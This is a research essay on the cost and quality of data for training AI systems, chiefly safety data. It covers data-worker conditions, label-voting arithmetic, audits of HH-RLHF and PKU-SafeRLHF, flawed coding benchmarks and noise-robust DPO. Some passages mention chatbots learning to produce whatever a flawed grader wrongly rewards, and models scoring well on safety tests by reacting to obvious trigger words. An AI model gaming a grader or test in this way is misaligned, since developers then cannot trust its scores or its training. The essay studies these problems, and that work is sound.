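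Time limits seem to shrink. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a translated report, is based on interviews with more than 30 data workers. Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed said that projects became more demanding over time, with shorter time limits and lower pay. A retail expert who had to write requests that a chatbot would fail to handle had her limit cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

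Workers who exceeded the limit risked losing their place on the project. A former television writer called Chris switched off the time-tracking software while he read his instructions, and if he ran out of time he finished the task unpaid. A strict limit in effect turns an hourly wage into payment per task. If careful workers hide their extra hours, the vendor's managers will see tasks logged at three and a half hours and may conclude that the limit is reasonable.

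To keep up, the retail expert also turned off the tracking software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT to help write her requests. She then asked another chatbot whether the result looked machine-written. Vendors strictly forbid using chatbots this way, and their employees described a constant struggle to filter out machine-written work. When they fail, a laboratory pays an expert's rate for a chatbot's work and may not know that it needs checking.

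Another problem is that sudden cancellations can waste training. Katya, a former journalist, liked her first Mercor project, which paid well and had other workers review her work. It stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over. She received a contract offer for another project on a Sunday evening, with training 45 minutes later. If safety data projects were cancelled as suddenly, laboratories would repeatedly lose people who had just learned to apply a difficult guideline. A laboratory might have good reasons to cancel, such as finding that the data didn't help, but it would have to pay to train people again if it resumed the work.

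Secrecy makes it harder for workers to notice mistakes. Managers told Katya only that the work was for "the client", and her contracts restricted what she could say about it. Laboratories want secrecy partly to hide their training priorities from competitors. But raters who know only a project's code name can't tell whether an instruction that favours US hotlines is a mistake. They would be more likely to question it if they knew that their self-harm labels would train a chatbot used in Kenya.

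These interviews can't show how often rushed or secretive projects produce bad data. People with complaints may be more willing to talk to a journalist, and the projects described mostly aimed to make models more capable. Mercor says it needs the tracking software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. Still, the accounts fit the theory that companies favor volume over care when customers can't easily tell careful work from careless work.

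### The price of a more accurate label

The usual way to get more accurate labels is to have several people label each item and take the majority label. The cost per corrected mistake depends on how often each rater is right.

Suppose each rater chooses correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right, which happens 51.2% of the time (0.8³), or if exactly two are, which happens 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Together, that makes 89.6%. The same method gives the figures for larger panels:

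| Raters per item | Majority is right | Wrong labels per 1,000 items | Extra labels per error removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 200 | – |
| 3 | 89.6% | 104 | 21 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 58 | 43 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 33 | 81 |

Going from one rater per item to three takes 2,000 extra labels per 1,000 items and removes 96 errors, or about 21 labels per error. Going from three raters to five takes another 2,000 labels and removes only 46 errors, or about 43 labels per error. If a careful comparison takes six minutes and the rater earns $30 an hour, each label costs $3 in wages. Removing an error then costs about $60 when going from one rater to three, $130 from three to five, and $240 from five to seven.

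A laboratory could reasonably stop at three raters, or even one, if a wrong label does little harm, so cutting repeat labels is not always a sign of neglect.

A laboratory could also get the same accuracy for less money. It could start with two raters and call in a third only when they disagree, which would happen on 32% of items. The result would be identical to having three raters every time, but removing each error would take about 14 extra labels instead of 21. Or it could hire better raters. One person who is right 90% of the time is slightly more accurate than a panel of three who are each right 80% of the time, and would be the better choice if they charged less than three times as much as one panel member.

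This depends on the raters making independent mistakes, and a badly written guideline can cause them to make the same one. Suppose the guideline doesn't mention checking a user's location, so every rater gets the same 15% of items wrong. On the other 85%, each rater is right about 94% of the time, which still gives 80% accuracy overall. A majority of three would now be right 84.2% of the time and a majority of five 84.8%, and adding more raters could never raise accuracy above 85%.

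The cost per correction also rises sharply, from about 48 extra labels for each error removed in the first step to about 290 in the second. Adding the missing line to the guideline and having one rater redo the 150 affected items in every 1,000 would fix about 141 errors for 150 labels, plus the time it took to find the problem. A manager who saw only that accuracy was 80% couldn't tell which of these situations the team was in, and might spend a lot of money on extra raters when the guideline needed to be corrected.

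The calculation also assumes that each item has a right answer. When people disagree because their values differ, extra raters give a better estimate of how opinions are split, but they don't remove errors.

### Buyers that test their data

Surge has done very well by promising higher-quality data, which suggests that laboratories can judge quality to some extent. If they couldn't, careful vendors would struggle to charge more, as in Akerlof's used-car market. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had been dismayed by the mislabelled data he received from vendors while working at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Surge recruited more selectively than Scale, checked work more strictly and paid workers better, and by 2024 it had overtaken Scale in revenue.

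Laboratories can also punish bad vendors. All of the developers use several suppliers and shift spending between them quickly. Chinese laboratories have become stricter, according to 硅星人Pro. They calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, training a model with and without a dataset to see what difference it makes. They have blacklisted vendors whose data they found to be very poor. ByteDance has combined several purchasing and quality-inspection teams into one senior department.

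Losing a customer doesn't prove that a vendor's data was bad, because customers leave for other reasons too. Many of Scale's customers left in 2025 after Meta bought 49% of it, because they doubted that it would stay neutral. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* (Palazzolo) notes that laboratories have also cut their spending at times.

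A broken reinforcement learning task can waste the computing power used to train on it as well as its purchase price. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each one. If one task in five were broken, the wasted computing power would average $480 across all tasks. A laboratory should be willing to pay up to that much per task for a check that caught every broken one.

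The 18 people who contributed to Barber and Denain's research took quality seriously. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling up "the number one bottleneck". Finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher at a newer laboratory described quality control as "grunt work" and worried about contractors secretly using chatbots. These comments suggest that spending more on checks wouldn't automatically improve them, because few people can do the work well.

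Tests catch bad safety data less reliably than bad coding data. A laboratory can train a model on a batch of coding tasks and see within days whether it writes better code. It can also test whether a batch of safety labels makes the model refuse more often. But a few thousand labels about a rare and serious crime might not visibly change the results of an ordinary test, whether the labels are right or wrong. Training on a single preference label also takes much less computing power than training on a reinforcement learning task, so a bad label wastes less of the laboratory's own money.

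### When a model does the labelling

Laboratories can avoid many of these costs by having a model do the labelling. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges responses against a list of written principles, replacing many of the human labels about harm. Human labels then became more expensive as chatbots improved. Fortune (2024) reported that hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label specialist data was driving up companies' costs.

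By 2025, laboratories were commonly paying experts to write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain so that a model can grade responses. One rubric published by OpenAI, for a question about an unresponsive neighbour, rewards advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, along with 16 other criteria. Rubric writers told The Verge that one rubric can easily take ten hours or more. Laboratories were ordering tens or hundreds of thousands of them for a training run.

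The savings come from using each rubric many times. At $85 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time costs $850. During training, the model might attempt the task 128 times. At ten minutes each, an expert would need another 21 hours to grade the attempts, which would cost about $1,800. A model could probably grade all of them for a few dollars. That would cut the laboratory's spending on the task by about two thirds and keep the expert's ten hours for the part that most needs expertise.

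Spending less on human labels doesn't necessarily lower quality. The effect depends on how well the model applies the rules compared with the people it replaces. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tested judged simple statements with about 94% accuracy. If human raters were each 80% accurate on the same statements, it would take a majority vote of five to match the model. On subtler questions, human raters could easily be more accurate than the model.

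A model's mistakes tend to be consistent rather than scattered like human errors, so asking the same model five times won't help much if it misunderstands the rule each time. Training can also make such a mistake worse, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the grader wrongly rewards. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered this their biggest quality concern, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to make a grader robust.

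This changes what a sensible curation budget looks like. A laboratory that saves $1,800 on grading could spend $200 of it on having an expert inspect a sample of the model's decisions, particularly unusual ones, and might get better labels for less money than before. If it spends nothing on inspection, it could end up with a very large number of labels with the same mistake. Spending on human feedback would fall in either case, so the fall alone is poor evidence of neglect.

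AI feedback hasn't reduced the overall demand for human data so far. Chen says laboratories still buy the older kinds of data as well as rubrics and environments. Some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in some areas, but Mercor thinks human experts will remain necessary in difficult, high-stakes fields such as law.

### How much goes to safety

None of these revenue figures or reported budgets lists safety data separately. Mercor's 91% figure describes the type of customer, not what the customer wanted the data for. The $1 billion Anthropic discussed spending was for reinforcement learning environments, which laboratories buy mainly to make models better at tasks like coding and office work. These public accounts therefore can't settle the claim that too little of the spending on data goes to safety data.

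There are hints that most of the money doesn't go to safety. Vendors told The Verge that the most popular subjects were those where answers are easy to verify and economically valuable, with software engineering first, then finance and consulting. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus heavily on what is valuable and quantifiable. Safety labels are often hard to verify, and much of their value goes to people who aren't customers.

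But a small share could still be the right one. A lab may need far fewer examples to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests than to teach it accounting, and it may generate most of the safety examples with another model. It may also pay for safety work that never appears in a vendor's accounts, such as its own red-teamers' salaries or the computing power used for AI feedback.

Outsiders' estimates of safety budgets are guesses for the same reason. Applying a 1% share for safety data to the $10 billion estimate for 2025 gives $100 million, while a 5% share gives $500 million. The $10 billion figure is uncertain and the percentages are invented, so the results are weak evidence that spending is either high or low.

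A laboratory could publish its annual spending on safety data, including staff and computing costs, alongside its spending on other post-training data without revealing its methods. If it also reported how much of the safety spending went to checking and updating labels, outsiders could begin to test whether it spends too little on quality control.

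## Audits of published preference and safety datasets

AI developers rarely reveal what they spend on checking safety data, but companies and universities have published some of the data, so anyone can count the bad labels. Several research groups have done this and reported error rates ranging from under 2% to over 80%, even for the same dataset, mainly because they counted different things.

### Three public datasets

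Anthropic released HH-RLHF, short for "helpful and harmless", in 2022. It contains 160,800 pairs of responses for training and 8,552 for testing. For about three quarters of the data, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the rest, they tried to provoke the chatbot and marked the more harmful response, which made the other the preferred one. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted over 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it.

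PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which people and models produced together. It also records the severity of the harm and its type, using 19 categories. Nvidia's HelpSteer scores about 37,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. It mostly covers capability, which makes it a useful comparison.

### Choosing between two bad responses

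Chehbouni and colleagues took a random tenth of HH-RLHF's roughly 42,000 "harmless" conversations and read the response the rater had preferred in each. They checked only whether the chatbot had declined to go along with the user's request, not whether the request was really harmful.

Only 11.8% of the 4,200 preferred responses were acceptable, meaning the chatbot refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters had preferred them because the alternative was worse.

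The raters may still have done their job properly. Someone who has to choose between a racist answer and a string of punctuation marks should choose the punctuation. Rechecking these labels would therefore have changed little. It would have helped more to throw out pairs with two bad answers before anyone rated them, or to pay someone to write a good refusal.

Anthropic also left harm undefined, hoping to collect a wider variety of conversations. The crowdworkers' attempts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one about what to write in alphabet soup. The dataset doesn't record how severe each attempt is, so they all count equally. A stricter guideline would have wasted fewer conversations but might also have produced fewer surprising attacks.

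Chehbouni and colleagues did the reading themselves, with one person per conversation, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed.

### "Safer" and "safe"

In May 2026, two groups published seemingly contradictory figures for the same datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated label noise with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels when a model's predictions suggest they are wrong. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, selected pairs to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. They used GPT-4o-mini to classify every response as safe or unsafe, and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

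| Dataset | Noise estimated by Pan and colleagues | Preferred responses judged unsafe | Rejected responses judged safe | Pairs that Kumar and colleagues kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | 6.6% | 87.2% | 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | 82.2% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | – | – | – |

Pan and colleagues estimate that PKU-SafeRLHF has the least noise of the three datasets, yet Kumar and colleagues discarded 84% of the pairs they took from it.

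Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car. One response suggests checking whether the doors are unlocked, and the other gives detailed instructions for defeating the lock. A rater marks the first as safer. The label is correct under the dataset's rule, so an audit for label noise should pass it. But a developer who trains a chatbot directly on the pair teaches it to give weak advice on breaking into cars. The pair could still be useful for a reward model, which has to learn that some harmful answers are worse than others.

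So the 82.2% shows that most of these pairs were unfit for Kumar and colleagues' purpose, but it is not an error rate. They also call the safety labels "effectively inverted", which is true of some pairs at most. In their example, a user wants to hide a licence plate to get free petrol. The preferred response discusses where to hide the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. But GPT-4o-mini judged only 2.1% of the rejected responses safe, so no more than 2.1% of the pairs can have an unsafe response preferred to a safe one. This upper limit is close to Pan and colleagues' 1.44%.

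PKU-SafeRLHF also comes with severity ratings, so a careful user could have removed the pairs with two harmful responses without hiring another judge. Part of the problem is that people use a dataset without reading how its makers defined the labels.

Kumar and colleagues kept even less of HH-RLHF, for a different reason. In most of the single-turn pairs they used, both responses were safe. A pair of answers about roasting a chicken can't teach a model to refuse, even if it is labelled correctly. Other pairs conflict with safety training. When a user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the rejected response was a polite refusal and the preferred one was "Sure, what's your question?" Even this label may have followed the rater's instructions, if those were to pick the more helpful response.

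The 6.6% of preferred responses judged unsafe is far lower than the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues found, partly because they read only the harmless conversations, which make up about 27% of the data. Spread over the whole dataset, their figure would be roughly 12%. The rest of the gap could come from the restriction to single-turn conversations or from a lenient judge.

### Why 39% may be too high

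The estimate of 38.97% label noise in HH-RLHF is probably too high. Pan and colleagues checked 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently scored each response without the other response in its pair.

Judging responses one at a time can make correct labels look wrong. If the quality of responses is evenly spread and raters always pick the better of two, a bad response wins in the quarter of pairs where both are worse than average, and a good response loses in the quarter where both are better. A model that judged quality perfectly but saw only one response at a time would therefore guess wrongly whether the response had won for about a quarter of the responses.

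Pan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The estimates are low for HelpSteer, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback (6.09%), a general dataset that GPT-4 labelled. For all three, Pan and colleagues used ratings of individual responses. The only other very high estimate, 47.77%, is for SHP, which records which of two comments people preferred. Nobody can tell how much of the 39% is real unless people check a sample of the flagged labels.

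### Models as auditors

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (July 2026), Song, Watson and colleagues looked for labels in HH-RLHF that clash with those of similar conversations. For each preference pair, they found the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts. They measured the probability a model assigned to the recorded label before and after showing it one of these conversations with its own label. They flagged the pair if these examples shifted the model's predictions unusually far in either direction.

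They flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair with the similar conversation that most contradicted it, and asked whether either label was objectively wrong. Gemini confirmed 191 errors, some of them in the comparison conversations.

Some of the errors are hard to dispute. In one example, a user who had been drinking claimed to feel fine and asked about driving home. One response advised against driving drunk and offered to call an Uber. The other, which the dataset labels as preferred, suggested trying to drive first to see how it went.

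Gemini found fault with 191 of the flagged pairs, which are 2.2% of the 8,552 pairs in the test set, but the true share of bad labels could be higher or lower. Gemini also found fault with 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. If it was right about the random pairs, the test set contains nearly 1,600 bad labels. But when Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two judges agreed on only 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38, or 0.4% of the test set.

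Differences in strictness can't explain most of the disagreement between the judges, though Song and colleagues attribute it mainly to them. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of the flagged pairs and Llama in 35%. If the two had differed only in strictness, they would have agreed on about 97% of pairs, but any two of the three judges agreed on only 60–68%. Judges who decided independently, each finding contradictions at its own rate, would have agreed on 53–57%. The verdicts therefore contain some information, but a single model's verdict is weak evidence that a particular label is wrong.

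The judges were also instructed to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, while Anthropic had asked the original raters of ordinary conversations to pick the more helpful response. Some of the labels counted as errors may therefore be correct under Anthropic's instructions.

As further evidence, Song and colleagues asked three chatbots which response they preferred. The chatbots disagreed with the dataset on about 37% of all test pairs, but on 73–83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed. This evidence is less convincing because the chatbots and the judges learned from similar data and, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, may share the same biases.

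Kumar and colleagues compared their model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two people who labelled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with their final labels on 93% of the responses. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had passed a response that the people considered unsafe. If it erred in the same direction on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true share of unsafe preferred responses is above 82.2%. But the 200 responses came from models in the experiments, not from the datasets, so the judge's accuracy on the datasets is unknown.

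Models may be more useful for deciding which labels people should check. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had models debate whether a response broke a written policy, and used the results to audit existing safety labels. They found some label noise in benchmarks, and suggest that the method could make human labellers' work easier.

### When the raters are inconsistent

Researchers can't test whether HH-RLHF's labellers would give the same answers again, because such datasets rarely contain two ratings of the same item by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore had to use other data for their April 2026 paper. They took prompts from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100. They found that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

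The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency doesn't average out, and including everyone makes the data more permissive. A vendor couldn't easily have screened out the less consistent raters, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

The 18.6% figure shows how much a safety label can depend on who rates the request, which is troubling for a developer that uses only a few raters per item. It isn't an error rate, because a person who scores nearly every request at 100 is very consistent but not necessarily right.

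### Test sets full of near-copies

Developers also need data to test whether their models are safe, and some of the most popular test sets are repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how similar the requests are within each of AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They compared the results with equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

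At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. Even at 0.99, which counts only almost exact copies, over 11% of AdvBench was duplicated. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16% for the 0.85 threshold, but that was still over four times the figure for its maths sample. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so a score based on 520 requests can reflect far fewer distinct tests.

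The requests also tend to be obviously harmful. Words like "steal" and phrases like "without getting caught" are common. Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers hide their intentions, so a model could do well on these tests by reacting to obvious words. This is plausible, but they don't compare their count of common phrases with real attacks, and some careless criminals surely do ask directly. The evidence of duplication is stronger. Golchin and Wetter also work for Labelbox, which sells data-labelling services and could benefit from doubts about free datasets.

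### Capability data has similar problems

If developers neglected only safety data, data about coding and other profitable skills should be much cleaner. Audits of coding tests suggest otherwise.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with automatic tests that decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the good ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), from OpenAI, reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, a solution could pass only if it included a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description.

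OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the flaw rate for all 500 should be lower. But even if the other 362 were perfect, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. A review in which models investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. As with Kumar and colleagues' judge, the review that relied on models missed problems that people caught.

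Capability training data has errors too. Song and colleagues searched HelpSteer2 for responses that had the top helpfulness score but the same faults as low-scoring ones. A student who asked for articles about road-reporting systems got a list of unverifiable sources, and that response scored 4 out of 4, while a similar answer full of unverifiable statistics scored 1. Gemini confirmed contradictions like this in 18 of 70 pairs that the method had flagged as suspicious, compared with 4 of 70 that it hadn't flagged.

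A fair comparison would apply one method to safety and capability data of the same kind. Pan and colleagues come closest to this. Among the datasets with individual ratings, their estimate is lower for PKU-SafeRLHF than for HelpSteer or UltraFeedback. Among those with comparisons, it is lower for HH-RLHF than for SHP, although HH-RLHF is mostly about ordinary helpfulness. These figures are no reason to think safety labels are especially bad. Bad labels may mean that developers check too little data of every kind, which would support the quality-control claim but not the safety-share claim.

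Companies may still have a stronger reason to find flaws in capability tests than in safety tests. A coding test that rejects correct solutions makes a company's models look worse than they are, while a safety test full of obvious trigger words makes them look better. OpenAI investigated the coding test SWE-bench Verified after progress on it had slowed. This incentive isn't decisive, since OpenAI also reported that scores were inflated because leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

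### Old data and missing prices

These audits cover only published data, and outsiders can't inspect the datasets that laboratories now use to train their products. HH-RLHF contains responses from 2022 chatbots, which often failed to produce a sensible sentence. Current models would give raters better responses to choose from, and laboratories now pay experts to write detailed grading criteria. The laboratories' private data could be much cleaner than HH-RLHF, or it could contain mistakes that are harder to find.

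The public datasets show how slowly shared data gets repaired. Chehbouni and colleagues described the problems with HH-RLHF in 2024. In 2026, two groups, Kumar and colleagues and Song and colleagues, each made their own cleaned version for training. Economic theory predicts this kind of duplicated effort when nobody has enough reason to fix a public good. But Anthropic may no longer need the dataset, in which case leaving it alone was sensible for the company.

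A high error rate does not show that a dataset was underfunded. OpenAI paid for three expert reviews of every candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, and the dataset still contained many flawed problems.

None of the audits compares the cost of correcting a dataset with the value of the improvement. At six minutes per pair and $30 an hour, having one person recheck each of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs would cost about $480,000 in wages. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but someone would have to train models on both the original and the corrected labels to find out whether it would be worth the money.

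## Experiments on what cleaner safety data buys

Researchers have tested how much clean labels help by training models on cleaner and noisier versions of the same data. Often they started with fairly clean labels and flipped some on purpose, so they knew how many were wrong. Cleaner data helped a great deal in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others, partly for arithmetic reasons.

### What random mistakes cost

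Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer response A to response B, which gives A a lead of 40 percentage points. Then a software bug flips 20% of the labels at random. A now wins 62% of the recorded comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), so its lead falls to 24 points, or 60% of what it was. *ROPO* (2024) gives the general rule. If the true share preferring A is P and the bug flips a fraction e of the labels, the recorded share is

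P + (1 − 2P)e

A's measured lead is therefore 1 − 2e times its true lead. When e is one half, the labels are random and the measured lead is zero.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect, because the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels. If the lead halves, a developer needs four times as many labels to measure it with the same relative precision. In general, if a share e of the labels is wrong, the developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times as much at 20% noise and 25 times as much at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a training method designed for noisy labels. By this measure, 100,000 labels with 20% wrong are as useful as about 36,000 correct ones.

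The formula also shows when cleaning beats buying. Suppose a new label costs c, checking an old one costs k, and checking lowers the error rate from e to e′. The money needed to check all N labels would buy another N × k/c labels with the old error rate. Cleaning therefore produces more useful data if

(1 − 2e′)² / (1 − 2e)² > 1 + k/c

The last two columns below show the most that a developer should pay to check a label, as a multiple of the price of a new one:

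| Labels that are wrong | Data needed, compared with perfect labels | Check that fixes every mistake | Check that leaves 5% wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 0.2 | – |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 40% | 25 times | 24 | 19 |

If a perfect check costs the same as a new label, cleaning existing labels is a better use of money than buying new ones once more than about 15% of the labels are wrong. Below that error rate, the developer is better off buying more labels or finding a cheaper check.

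It is cheaper to check only the labels that look suspicious. Suppose 20% of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a tool flags 30% of the labels, including three quarters of the wrong ones. Correcting the flagged mistakes would leave 5% of the labels wrong and increase the useful data by 125%. Spending the same money on new labels would increase it by 30%. Discarding wrong labels without replacing them can also help, since 80,000 correct labels are more than twice as useful as the original 100,000.

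The formula undercounts the value of new labels because they usually come with new prompts. A model trained on a perfectly accurate dataset with nothing about malware will not learn much about refusing to write malware. The formula measures precision, but a developer who already has far more data than the model needs may gain nothing from more precision.

### Mistakes that never average out

All of this assumes the mistakes are random. Suppose instead that 1% of the pairs in a dataset concern people in distress outside the United States, and 80% of the labels on those pairs mistakenly favour the response with the US hotline. If every other label is right, only 0.8% of all labels are wrong, and the formula would wrongly suggest that buying about 3% more data makes up for them.

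But the extra data wouldn't help the people in Nairobi. On the affected pairs, 1 − 2e is −0.6, so the labels favour the wrong answer on average. With ten times as many labels, the model would learn the wrong answer more reliably. Fixing the guideline and relabelling the 1,000 affected pairs in a dataset of 100,000 would cost only about $3,000, at $3 in wages per label.

A low average error rate can hide the mistakes that most need fixing. This matters for interpreting the experiments, because most of them flip labels at random, which is the kind of mistake that extra data can fix.

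### Training that allows for bad labels

A developer can change how the model learns from its labels instead of cleaning them. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how to do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs.

DPO keeps a frozen copy of the chatbot from before training, called the reference model. For each pair, it measures how far training has moved the chatbot towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one:

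h = log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the chatbot would write the chosen response, and π_ref(chosen) is the same probability for the reference model. Training tries to minimise the loss

L = −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The setting β controls how closely the chatbot stays to the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and training has made the chosen response twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. Then h is log 4, and σ(βh), the implied probability that the recorded choice is right, is 0.8. The loss is 0.22. If someone had recorded the choice backwards, the loss would be 1.61, and training would push the chatbot towards the worse response.

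With 20% of labels flipped, the average loss at this point is 0.50 instead of 0.22. The robust version of DPO corrects for this by combining the loss for the label as recorded with the loss for the opposite label:

L_robust = [(1 − e) × L(as recorded) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

For a correct label, this gives (0.8 × 0.22 − 0.2 × 1.61) / 0.6, or −0.24. For a flipped label, it gives (0.8 × 1.61 − 0.2 × 0.22) / 0.6, or 2.07. There are four correct labels for every flipped one, so the average is 0.22, the same as with perfect labels.

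Robust DPO removes the bias that flipped labels introduce, without identifying which labels are wrong. It gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct ones outnumbering them. This also makes the training signal noisier, and the method can't recover the information lost to the flips, so it still needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data.

It also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the prompt, and that the developer knows the error rate. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by trying several values and keeping the one that works best. The hotline labels badly violate the first assumption, since the error rate is 80% on a few pairs and zero on the rest. A developer who set e to the average of 0.8% would still get a chatbot that recommends the US hotline.

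Where the assumptions hold, the method can work very well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, while robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. When they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, the flips lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.78, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

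According to the formula, those 10,000 labels were worth only about 400 clean ones. That was apparently enough, but the task is fairly easy, and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone. Practitioners had already been using a more cautious loss that treats each label as uncertain, but it scored 0.83, worse than ordinary DPO.

Chowdhury and colleagues assumed that 10% of the labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data were wrong. Robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. The gain over ordinary DPO is modest, but it required no new labels and no rechecking of existing ones.

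### How much noise a model can tolerate

Models can learn from preference labels even when many of them are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on two tasks with three types of noise. When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons with the model before training. With completely random labels it won less than half, so training had made it worse.

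This pattern fits the arithmetic. Raising the noise from zero to 10% removes about a third of the useful data, while raising it from 40% to 45% removes three quarters of what was left at 40%. A developer with plenty of data might not notice the first loss.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study when noise does little harm. They consider a model that represents prompts as points in space, where prompts that call for one answer cluster in one direction and prompts that call for the opposite answer cluster in another. If the clusters are tight and far apart, and there are enough examples, the model will make almost no mistakes even when the noise is fairly close to 50%. The amount of data needed rises steeply with noise if the clusters are loose or close together.

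They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about two behaviours, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One behaviour was a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals between agents that can't communicate. The model already separated these statements clearly, and its accuracy held up well as more labels were flipped. The other behaviour was a desire to remove safety precautions. The model separated those statements less than a third as well, and its accuracy began to fall steadily with fewer labels flipped.

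Many safety judgements depend on small differences, such as whether a sympathetic response mentions a local service. Im and Li's results suggest that noise does the most damage in these cases, though two behaviours are too few to show that safety labels are always more sensitive to it. They also found that noise did less damage to an instruction-tuned version of Llama than to the base model, and more damage to a smaller model. Labels that were too noisy for an old model might therefore be good enough for a new one.

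Im and Li suggest measuring how well a model separates the two kinds of example before choosing a training method. Because this measurement requires only the model and the existing data, a laboratory could also use it to decide which labels to recheck.

Poor fine-tuning examples may also matter less if a lot of preference training follows. In an experiment with film reviews, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) added responses from an untuned model to the fine-tuning examples but did not change the preference pairs. The resulting model was clearly worse at first than one trained without the added responses, but the gap closed once preference training had moved both models far enough from their starting points.

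### A better reward model, a slightly safer chatbot

Cleaning can also improve a reward model much more than it improves the chatbot. In the study of optimal transport by Pan and colleagues, the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and compared ways of training a reward model on them. (Optimal transport is a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points at the lowest total cost.)

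Their method compares each label with the reward model's scores for similar responses. It then ignores the labels that fit worst, up to the share it estimates to be wrong. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model trained this way explained 77% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 64% for ordinary training. On HelpSteer, the figure rose from 9% to 31%.

The researchers then used the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models to train two chatbots and had another model judge the chatbots' answers to adversarial prompts:

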